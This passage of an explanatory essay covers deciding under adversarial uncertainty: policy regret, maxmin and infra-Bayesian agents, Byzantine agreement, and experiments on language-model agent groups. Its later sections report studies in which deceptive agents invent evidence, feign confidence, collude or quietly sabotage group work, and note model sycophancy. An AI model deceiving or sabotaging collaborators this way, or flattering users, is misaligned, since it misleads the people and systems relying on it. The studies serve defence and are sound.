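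Some added regret proportional to C is unavoidable if regret is measured by the arms' true averages. An opponent who can change rewards by a total of C can lower the better of two arms by its advantage Δ for C/Δ rounds. During those rounds the arms look identical, so for one of the two possible orderings the agent chooses the worse arm at least half the time and loses about C/2. Dann and colleagues prove a smaller added regret, of order √(C(log T)/Δ), but they measure it by the rewards after the opponent has changed them. That is the right measure if the opponent changes what the agent really receives. A news site that wants genuine readers should use the true averages.

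### Experts who share a lie

Low regret means only that the agent does nearly as well as its best expert. Suppose ten experts advise an agent on which supplier to use, and all ten rely on the same planted review. They recommend the same bad supplier every week, the agent follows them, and its regret is zero. More experts don't help unless at least one has a different source. Adding a rule such as "buy nothing" to the experts also helps, because the agent then can't do much worse than that rule.

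The agent also needs to observe the true losses. If it scores its experts by ratings that the supplier writes, exponential weights will favor the expert who best predicts those ratings. The bound still holds for the losses the agent recorded, but it guarantees nothing about what the purchases were worth.

### Opponents who would have reacted

Regret compares the agent's choices with a fixed alternative, assuming the opponent would have made the same moves either way. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts the weather, where this assumption is reasonable, with a stock market, where other traders respond to what the agent does.

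Suppose an agent can check a supplier's invoice each week at a cost of 0.1. The supplier overcharges by 0.5 whenever the agent didn't check the week before, and the agent can't recover the money. In any week, checking only adds to the cost, because the supplier has already decided whether to overcharge. A method that minimises ordinary regret therefore learns never to check. Over 1,000 weeks it loses about 500 and has no ordinary regret, although checking every week would have cost 100.

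Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by following the alternative from the start, with the opponent reacting to that alternative. In the example, never checking has a policy regret of about 400.

No agent can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that looks only at the agent's first action. If the agent starts with one particular action, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. An agent that chooses its first action uniformly at random from ten options therefore has an expected policy regret of about T/10 over T rounds.

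The agent can do better if the opponent reacts only to its last few actions. Arora and colleagues have the agent repeat each action for a whole batch of rounds and learn from the batch's average loss. In batches of ten weeks, the average weekly loss is between 0.10 and 0.15 if the agent checks and between 0.45 and 0.50 if it doesn't, so it learns to check. For an ordinary bandit problem, policy regret then grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T, or about 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes a similar assumption for more complex games, that the opponent's response depends in a fixed way on the agent's recent policies. An agent that uses these methods therefore assumes that its opponent eventually forgets what it did.

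## Should an agent hold a set of beliefs and prepare for the worst?

An agent often knows something about its opponent but not enough to assign probabilities. For example, it may know that a supplier's reviews are either honest or written by the supplier, and what each case would imply, but have no basis for saying how likely each is. A Bayesian agent has to assign a probability anyway. An agent can instead keep a set of probabilities, one for each thing the opponent might be doing, and choose an act that gives acceptable results under all of them. Philosophers call this approach imprecise probability, and many call the set a credal set.

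*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on either colour from the first urn than on either colour from the second. No single probability fits these choices, because red and black in the second urn would both have to be less than 50% likely. The choices make sense if people consider many possible mixtures and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a rival explanation, that people are used to bets in which the other side can manipulate the odds, so they treat the second urn as if an opponent had filled it.

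An agent can protect itself from the second urn by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, like the coin bettor who calls at random. Under one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, mixing two equally good acts in this way never gives a worse one. They proved that an agent satisfies this condition and four others exactly when it acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and chose the act whose lowest expected utility across that set is highest.

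### Two ways to prepare for the worst

Let C be the agent's set of probabilities and u its utility. The maxmin rule chooses the act f with the highest value of

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

The minimax-regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each act with the best one available. Under a given P, the regret of f is the expected utility of the best act minus that of f. The agent chooses the act whose largest regret over C is smallest. Regret here applies to a single decision and doesn't add up over many rounds as it does in repeated play.

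Suppose a full order from a good supplier gains 100 and a trial order gains 50. A full order from a bad supplier loses 80 and a trial order loses 20. If the supplier's reviews are honest, the probability that the supplier is good is 90%. If the supplier wrote the reviews, the probability is 20%.

| Act | Expected gain, honest reviews | Expected gain, planted reviews | Average if 20% likely to be planted | Worst case | Largest regret |
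|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | 82 | −44 | 56.8 | −44 | 44 |
| Trial order | 43 | −6 | 33.2 | −6 | 39 |
| No order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |

A Bayesian agent that thinks the reviews are 20% likely to be planted places a full order. A maxmin agent orders nothing, and an agent that uses minimax regret places the trial order. Huber's capped likelihood ratio is also a maxmin rule, for the set of all distributions an opponent can produce by contaminating a fixed share of the reports.

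### Updating a set

The standard way to update a set of beliefs is to apply Bayes' rule to every member that gave the evidence a positive probability. Suppose the agent's probabilities for H range from 10% to 90%, and it receives a report for H from a source that is right 80% of the time. The range becomes 31% to 97%. After five independent reports for H, every member puts the probability of H above 99%.

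If the range starts at 0% to 100%, however, it stays there after any number of such reports, because some members started arbitrarily close to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. A narrower range has the same problem if the source may be hostile. If, under some members, an opponent writes every report and always favours H, then reports for H have a likelihood ratio of 1 under those members, and the bottom of the range stays at 10%.

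Some authors have suggested dropping members that explain the data badly. This helps against inertia, but it can remove the wrong members. Suppose the agent drops any member that gave the evidence less than 1% of the probability that the best member gave it. After 21 reports in a row for H, it will have dropped every member with an honest source. The member with an always-favourable opponent gave those reports a probability of 1, while even an 80% accurate honest source would produce them less than 1% of the time.

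### Reports that widen the range

Learning something can also make a set of beliefs less precise. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of the agent's sight, and an informant who can see it reports the result. The probability t that he tells the truth may be anything from 10% to 90%. Before the report, every member of the set gives heads a probability of 50%. Afterwards, the probability of heads is t if he said "heads" and 1 − t if he said "tails". Either report widens the range from exactly 50% to between 10% and 90%, an effect called dilation.

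The philosopher Roger White objects that if an agent knows it will end up with this range, it should already have it. The usual reply is that the range doesn't fully describe the set. The member that reaches 90% after "heads" is the one that falls to 10% after "tails", so each member still averages 50% over the possible reports.

That reply doesn't remove the practical difficulty. Suppose the agent can bet on heads, winning 15 or losing 10. Before the report, the bet is worth 2.5 under every member. After either report, its worst case is

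0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.5,

so a maxmin agent refuses. It planned to bet and now abandons the plan whatever it hears, which is an example of dynamic inconsistency. It would even have paid up to 2.5 to avoid hearing the report. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) considers dilation much less worrying than a guaranteed loss, because a wider range only leads the agent to decline a bet. But an opponent may want exactly that, and here he could get it by sending an unreliable report.

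Adam Elga describes a related problem in which an agent is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. One bet wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Together they guarantee a gain of 5. A maxmin agent that considers each bet separately refuses both, because each could lose 10.

In both examples, the agent can avoid the trouble by choosing a complete plan in advance and sticking to it. The best plans are to bet regardless of what the informant says and to accept both of Elga's bets. But the agent has to know which offers are coming, and it must follow the plan even when the next step looks bad by itself. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two other remedies for dilation: changing the update rule and excluding the sets that cause it. In the informant example, excluding those sets would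 require the agent to claim to know more about the informant than it does.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy proposed an agent design based on sets of beliefs in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They wanted to handle non-realizability, where none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning then no longer apply, and the agent can become confident of something false. Non-realizability is likely when the agent faces an opponent, because it can hardly include among its hypotheses an exact model of someone who is at least as complex as itself and is also modelling it.

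An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that a source's readings are correct on average. An opponent may then choose anything that fits this description. The agent still has to assume that at least one of its hypotheses is true.

Its update rule also prevents the inconsistency in the coin example. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain that each member of the set consists of a weighted probability distribution and a constant. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds to the constant what its plan would have earned in them. Take the member in which the informant tells the truth 10% of the time. Weighted by the probability of each report, betting after "heads" contributes −3.75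 to the plan's expected value, and betting after "tails" contributes 6.25. An ordinary maxmin agent that has heard "heads" considers only the loss. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts the 6.25, so it bets, because the plan is still worth 2.5 under this member and every other.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, state what such an agent can guarantee in repeated choices between arms. An opponent first picks the true hypothesis h from a known class. In each round the agent picks an arm x, and the opponent picks any distribution of outcomes in the set h(x). Let V be the highest average reward that an agent that knew h could guarantee with a single arm. Regret over T rounds is then

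TV − the agent's expected total reward.

This standard is easier to meet than matching the best arm in hindsight. If the opponent plays more favorably than h requires, the agent can have no regret without taking advantage of that.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) showed that regret of order √T is possible for a large class of these problems, but left open when an agent can achieve it efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak found a method that runs in polynomial time for one special case, in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. In a simpler version of their method, the agent plays one arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It assumes that the opponent can produce only averages similar to those the agent has already seen, and plays the arm with the best worst case under this assumption. If the next average doesn't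 fit the assumption, the agent widens it. This can happen only a few times, and the agent never has to learn about harmful outcomes that the opponent doesn't use. The simpler version's regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so no fast method exists for them unless P = NP. Another problem arises when two agents learn about each other. A strategy that does well against every strategy in a class may itself fall outside the class, and then at least one agent has no exact hypothesis for its opponent. Kosoy and Pathak say that finding a general and natural class that avoids this problem is still an open question. Aryal and colleagues have written a working program, which they describe as the first infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only decisions that have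 no lasting consequences.

### Evidence of unknown quality

A maxmin agent plans for the worst case, so if its evidence may be worthless, it treats the evidence as worthless and learns nothing. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) therefore uses minimax regret, which also penalises an agent for ignoring good evidence.

In the main example, H has a prior probability of 50%. The agent will receive n independent signals, each of which points to the truth with the same unknown probability π, between 50% and 100%. Before seeing them, the agent chooses a rule that turns the number of signals for H into a belief. The agent's regret is the expected squared difference between this belief and the belief of an "oracle" who sees the same signals and knows π. An opponent called Nature chooses π, possibly at random, to make the regret as large as possible.

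With a single signal for H, the agent should believe H with probability 75%. The oracle would believe H with probability 50% if the signal is worthless and 100% if it is perfect, so the agent's belief is at most 25 percentage points from the oracle's and its regret is at most 0.0625. Nature's best strategy is to choose between these two extremes with equal probability.

When there are many signals, perfect ones would soon give themselves away. Nature instead sends pure noise with a probability of about 52%, and otherwise sets

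π = 1/2 + 0.8/√n.

The precision is then 58% for 100 signals and 50.8% for 10,000. In both cases, the expected surplus of correct signals is about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. If the precision fell toward 50% more slowly than 1/√n, the agent could tell the signals from noise and learn the truth. If it fell faster, even the oracle would learn nothing, so the agent would have no regret. Che and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for any finite set of signals and many ways of measuring error.

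Let z be the number of standard deviations by which signals for H exceed half of the total. For large samples, the agent's belief should be

(1 − w + wA) / (2(1 − w) + w(A + B)),

where A = e^(2cz − 2c²), B = e^(−2cz − 2c²), c is about 0.799 and w about 0.476. This gives 68% for z = 1, 88% for z = 2 and 97% for z = 3. If 5,100 of 10,000 signals favour H, z is 2 and the agent stops at 88%. An oracle who knew that the signals were 51% accurate would be 99.97% sure.

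By this formula, the agent's worst-case regret falls toward about 0.033 as the data grow, which is still about half the regret it could guarantee with one signal.

The agent does learn from any fixed source that is even slightly informative, because enough data will eventually show whether H is true. In the worst case, Nature instead picks a new, weaker source for each sample size. Even with a fixed source, the agent learns slowly. Its squared error shrinks like e^(−K√n), where K depends on π, while the oracle's shrinks exponentially in n. Suppose 60% of the signals favour H and the source is in fact 60% accurate. After 100 signals, the oracle is 99.97% sure of H and the agent is 88% sure. The agent needs about 900 signals to reach 99.97%.

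Nature can weaken the evidence but can't reverse it. If π could also be below one half, a large surplus of signals for H might come from a source that is usually wrong. By symmetry, the agent's best rule would then be to stay at 50% whatever it saw.

### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues tested how much reward an agent loses by preparing for the worst. The agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 70% and another that does so with probability 30%. In a risky world, the 70% arm also has a trap that occasionally takes away 1,000. The Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the safe and risky worlds, while the infra-Bayesian agent considers both possible without assigning them probabilities. The table shows the median regret of agents that always chose the arm that looked best.

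| Chance that the world is risky | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, correct prior | Bayesian that puts the chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The reported figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. In a typical safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. A Bayesian agent could be just as cautious without using a set of probabilities. Under these payoffs, the better-paying arm is worth the risk only if the chance of a trap is below 4%, so a Bayesian agent that put the chance at 5% would also have avoided it.

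In another test, the first arm pays with a probability between 30% and 70% and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%, and both probabilities may change every round. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm had paid more for a thousand rounds. That is reasonable if an opponent may be setting a trap, but if the variation is only noise, the agent is ignoring useful evidence.

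The choice of set can matter as much as the choice of a prior. If planted reviews implied a 30% chance of a good supplier instead of 20%, an agent using maxmin would place a trial order instead of no order. If honest reviews implied 99% instead of 90%, it would still place no order, because maxmin depends only on the worst case. Minimax regret depends on both ends of the set, but an agent using it can change its choice when it gains an option it doesn't use. Suppose the agent could report the supplier for fraud instead of ordering, gaining 90 if the reviews were planted and losing 20 if they were honest. The largest regrets would then be 134 for a full order, 96 for a trial order, 90 for no order and 102 for reporting. The agent would switch from a trial order to no order, even though it wouldn't report the supplier.

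Critics also ask how an agent that can't justify a single probability could justify the exact edges of a set. Using a set of sets would raise the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief needs only as much detail as the problem requires. An agent facing an opponent can sometimes set the edges using facts about the opponent's access, such as how many reviews the supplier could have written. Without such facts, it has to guess the edges, just as a Bayesian agent has to guess its prior.

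## How can a group of agents agree when some of them lie?

An agent that can't tell how much to trust a source can ask other agents what they have seen. But if some of those agents lie, the honest ones may end up acting against each other.

Suppose five agents must all use the same supplier, A or B, and decide by majority vote. Two honest agents favour A, two favour B, and the fifth lies, telling A's supporters that it votes for A and B's supporters that it votes for B. Each side counts three votes to two in its own favour, so the honest agents order from different suppliers.

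The liar has a Byzantine fault, so it may do anything, including telling different agents different things. A crash fault is milder, because the agent stops sending messages but everything it sent earlier was correct. If the fifth agent had crashed halfway through sending out its vote, the agents that received the vote could have passed it on to the rest. This is less reliable when agents may lie, because a liar can also lie about what it received.

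### Three generals

In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described the difficulty as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

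A group with such a procedure can also vote safely. Each member takes a turn as commander and sends out its own vote, so all the honest members end up with the same list of votes.

Three generals can't meet both conditions if one of them may be a traitor and their messages are unsigned. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent the lieutenants different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages either way, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who receives "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

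Larger groups have the same problem if a third of their members may be traitors. Suppose six generals had a method that could cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would still work. But no method works for three generals when one may be a traitor, so the method for six can't exist. A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where the loyal generals only have to attack within, say, ten minutes of each other.

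Four generals can agree even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each then follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

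With more traitors, the lieutenants must also relay the reports they receive from each other, and so on. The number of messages grows quickly. One order takes 9 messages among four generals with one possible traitor, 156 among seven with two, and 3,609 among ten with three.

### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it, so a treacherous lieutenant can't invent an order from the commander. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other, conclude that he is a traitor, and follow a rule they fixed in advance, such as "retreat". The loyal generals in a group of three can therefore agree even if one of the three is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues prove that if nobody can forge signatures, loyal generals can agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are.

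A vote requires more honest members than liars, because liars who cast most of the votes can choose the outcome even if everyone agrees on what the votes were. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, the 1980 paper by Pease, Shostak and Lamport that introduced the problem, gives 2f + 1 as a sufficient group size for f liars when members sign their messages.

### How long to wait

These results assume that every message arrives and that a general can tell when someone has failed to send one. In practice, this means messages have a known deadline. With a deadline, a group can still agree after any number of crashes, as long as one member is left. If at most f members can crash, the members repeat everything they have heard for f + 1 rounds. At least one round then passes without a crash, and after it all the survivors have the same information.

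Without a known deadline, a slow agent looks the same as one that has crashed. An agent that waits for all n members might wait forever, so it has to act once it has heard from n − f of them. Two agents may hear from different sets of members, but the sets share at least n − 2f members. If agents can only crash, one shared member is enough to prevent conflicting decisions, so the group needs at least 2f + 1 members. If agents can lie, all f liars may be among the shared members, and at least one more shared member must be honest, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which means n must be at least 3f + 1. Signatures don't lower this number, because a liar can sign two conflicting messages and the honest agents may act before comparing them.

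| How f members may fail | Group size needed with a known deadline | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| They stop | f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| They lie, but all messages carry signatures | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| They lie, and messages are unsigned | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

The last column assumes that delays eventually become short enough, even if nobody knows when. If they might always be too long, no procedure without random choices can guarantee a decision, even when nobody lies and at most one member can crash.

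### Agreeing on something false

Both of the generals' conditions can be met even when the order is bad. If every honest agent has read the same planted review, a perfect protocol will make them all agree on the bad supplier. To reach the truth, the honest agents also need informative evidence that outweighs whatever the liars contribute.

In *Deception in Social Learning*, Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021) worked out when malicious agents mislead a network, using one model. In each round, every agent observes a signal about which of two hypotheses is true and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It then averages its log-odds with those of its neighbours, giving each a fixed weight. Malicious agents follow the same procedure but use false likelihoods for their own signals, so they are hard to tell from honest agents.

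Let uₖ be agent k's centrality, which measures its long-run influence on the network. For an honest agent, let hₖ be the average log-odds that one of its signals adds in favour of the truth. For a malicious agent, let mₖ be the average log-odds it adds against the truth. All the agents' beliefs converge to the false hypothesis if

sum of uₖhₖ over honest agents < sum of uₖmₖ over malicious agents,

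and to the truth if the inequality goes the other way.

Suppose ten agents have equal influence and their signals are right 60% of the time. In natural logarithms, each honest agent adds 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.081, toward the truth per round. A liar treats its own signals as 99% reliable but reads them backwards, so it adds 0.2 × ln(0.99/0.01), or 0.92, against the truth. The nine honest agents together add 0.73, so this one liar eventually makes the network certain of the false hypothesis. It could do the same to eleven honest agents. The liar doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true, because reading its signals backwards works in either case.

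A faulty agent would do much less damage. If its sensor gave random readings and it still treated them as 99% reliable, its errors would cancel over time and the network would learn the truth.

The liar succeeds because honest agents give extreme beliefs full weight. Ntemos and colleagues cite methods in which each agent discards some of the beliefs it receives, in proportion to the number of liars it is meant to withstand. Each agent then needs more neighbours than there are liars, or it may discard every belief it receives.

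### Can language-model agents agree?

Classical protocols assume that honest members follow the procedure exactly, but a language-model agent decides what to do from a prompt, and its decisions vary from run to run. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether such agents could agree on a number. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents shared their current numbers and their reasons, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents finished with the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer any number over another.

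Only 41.6% of 600 runs without liars succeeded. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. A simple program would have succeeded every time, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

Telling the agents that liars might be present also made agreement harder. In runs with no liars, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention liars to 59.1% when it said there might be some.

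Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to groups of eight honest agents. Even one liar greatly reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely agreed on an invalid number. The stopping rule partly explains why liars could cause delay so easily. If four liars in a group of twelve never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must do so to end the game, so one hesitant honest agent can prolong it.

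These liars were weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem because they had to send the same message to everyone. The results therefore show more about how well the honest agents follow a procedure than about the theoretical limit. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) supports this explanation. Its language-model agents also failed to agree when less than a third of the group were liars. Adding a classical filter, which discards extreme values before an agent updates, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

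### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that groups of language-model agents could reach correct answers even when six of their seven members were malicious. This seems to break the one-third limit. When all seven agents could communicate, their consensus was right on 90% of maths questions and 80% of questions that tested safety judgements.

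The "malicious" agents in this test were instances of GPT-3.5-turbo, and the honest one was the stronger GPT-4o-mini. The published prompts contain no instruction to deceive. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models usually got them right and weak ones often didn't. On the maths questions, 44 of the agents' 70 first answers (63%) were correct. The honest agent gave at most ten of those, so the "malicious" agents were right at least 34 times out of 60.

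In a second experiment, only one agent in seven was right at first in each group, yet the consensus was always correct. A small classifier used each model's internal activity to estimate how likely its answer was to be right, and the group chose the answer with the highest average estimate. Zheng and colleagues had trained the classifier on examples labelled as correct or incorrect, so the group had an independent way to check answers, which the generals don't have. An opponent who ran an agent on his own computer could also send the classifier false data.

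Neither experiment contradicts the one-third limit. The limit concerns whether honest members can agree whatever the dishonest members do, even when they can't judge an order by its content. A single honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy against particular weak models, on questions where an agent can often recognise a good answer. The results show that a competent agent can often resist a majority that makes mistakes.

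### Judging an answer instead of its author

In another version of Zheng and colleagues' method, agents state their own confidence and the group gives more weight to confident ones, so a liar can gain influence by claiming to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four strong honest agents, two weaker honest agents and one adversary that submitted a weak model's answers with 100% confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% before they communicated to 14.3% afterwards. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it fell from 61.9% to zero.

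Lee and colleagues propose that each agent should instead score its neighbours' answers itself. In every round, an agent does the following:

1. It scores its own answer and those of its neighbours.
2. It discards up to F of the neighbours' answers with the lowest scores, but only those that score below its own.
3. It revises its answer using the ones that remain.

The network also needs enough connections that it doesn't split into parts that no longer influence each other when agents discard answers. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent should be able to withstand.

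With this method, the average accuracy on the commonsense questions was 69.5% both before and after the agents communicated, and a majority vote was right 83.3% of the time. In a test on harder competition problems, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries. The majority vote was right on 93.3% of problems, compared with 10% when agents relied on stated confidence. The adversaries made up more than a third of the group, but this doesn't contradict the limit either, because the honest agents could judge answers by their content. The honest agents had solved every problem before they communicated, so even with the filter they would have done better to ignore the group.

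The method depends on agents being good judges. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong answer. They also tested only one kind of adversary, which didn't adapt its answers to get past the filter.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, assign the judging to a separate group of evaluators, who sign their messages and must respond by a deadline. The system combines their scores with a geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. In one example with eight honest evaluators, it chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators but a false one with seven, even though seven out of fifteen is a minority. As with an ordinary median, liars can shift the result a long way before they make up half of the group, especially if the honest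 scores vary widely.

### One deceiver among honest helpers

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) found in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* that a single deceptive agent can cancel the benefit of working as a group. They studied a system in which three agents write answers, three more revise them, and a seventh writes the final answer. On a test of general questions, the group's answers beat a reference model's 49.2% of the time, but only 37.9% of the time when one agent was deceptive.

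The most severe failure was in a reading test. The final agent couldn't see the passage, so it relied on arguments from six other agents, each of which had only part of it. It answered 92.8% of questions correctly when the other agents were honest and 37.9% when it had no help. One deceptive agent among the six reduced its accuracy to 44.3%. The deceptive agent was in the second group and ignored what the first group had written.

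Wolf and colleagues also compared honest mistakes with deception. Some agents were given a wrong answer, believed it and argued for it. Others knew the correct answer but argued against it and for the wrong one, and could invent evidence. The deceivers consistently did more harm. The mistaken agents all argued for the same wrong answer, though, so their errors weren't random. Agents that made unrelated mistakes would probably have done less harm than either kind.

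Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing weak honest agents with adversaries while keeping four strong agents. When everyone could communicate, their method's majority vote was right on 83% of problems with one adversary and two weak agents, and on 93% with three adversaries and no weak agents. These results don't show that adversaries are harmless, because there were only 30 problems and the adversaries submitted a weak model's answers, so they differed from the weak agents mainly in their false confidence and refusal to learn.

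Liars can do more damage by working together. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, put two liars in each group of five, which discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. The groups answered 35.67% of questions correctly when the liars acted separately, and 30.33% when the liars could see each other's arguments and either support them or add new ones. The difference was larger for some models, such as GPT-5-Nano, whose groups fell from 18.5% to 6.5% on a test of logical reasoning.

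Two liars can't outvote three honest agents who agree on the right answer, so these groups must have failed because at least one honest agent was mistaken or changed its mind during the discussion. Luo and colleagues had another language model check each sentence of the discussion, correct errors and exclude suspicious agents from the vote. This raised the success rate to about 70% against both kinds of attack but took roughly twice as much computation. The defence depends on the liars being unable to influence the checker.

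A saboteur can also do harm without saying anything obviously false. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that seemed cooperative while they steered the group towards worse solutions or wasted its time. On programming tasks, the most harmful saboteur reduced accuracy from 84% to 51% when all agents discussed the problem as equals, and from 72% to 56% when a coordinator gave out the work and combined the results. Xie and colleagues warn, however, that a coordinated group may be highly vulnerable if the coordinator is the saboteur. Saboteurs that only caused delay had little effect on accuracy, but on one test of general knowledge they made groups of equals produce 68% more text.

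Most of these experiments use opponents that follow a fixed script or a few simple rules. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) also describes earlier attacks on groups of language models as mostly static or external. An opponent that learned from the group's reactions might do better.

### Copies of one witness

Adding honest agents helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

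k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

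In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

Running the same model several times helps even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found a correlation close to 1 between repeated judgements by one model. For small models estimating unknown quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Debate improved on a single agent by only 2% to 8%. If the errors had been independent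 and unbiased, combining 30 answers would have reduced error by 57% to 85%.

A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. An agent that sees only the votes could easily mistake these shared errors for independent agreement.

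Shared weaknesses also matter for Byzantine agreement, because the number of faulty members, f, must include everyone who might fail together. Seven independent agents could tolerate two liars, but if all seven run the same model, an opponent who finds a text that misleads it may cause them all to fail at once. With unsigned messages, a group split equally among several models needs at least four models to tolerate the failure of one, since each model must account for less than a third of the group.

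Even four models may not be enough if one text can mislead several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, which suggests choosing models from different developers. But the study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so replacing weak models with better ones may make a group's errors less independent.

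## Do language models discount sources that may deceive them?

A language model often has to decide how much to trust a person or document that suggests an answer. Under Bayes' rule, it should move towards the suggestion if the source is reliable, not move if the source is guessing, and move away if the source is usually wrong. Many models instead tend to agree with whatever a user says, even about facts, which researchers call sycophancy. Such a model assigns too high a likelihood ratio to the user's statement.

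### A hint from a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this ratio with four-option questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. For each question they picked one option, right or wrong, and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", with a friend or a dog as the source in other versions. Each model answered each prompt 200 or 500 times, reasoning before every answer. They used the share of runs that ended in the suggested option as its probability. The change in the option's log-odds (here in natural logarithms) when the hint was added shows how much the hint counted as evidence.

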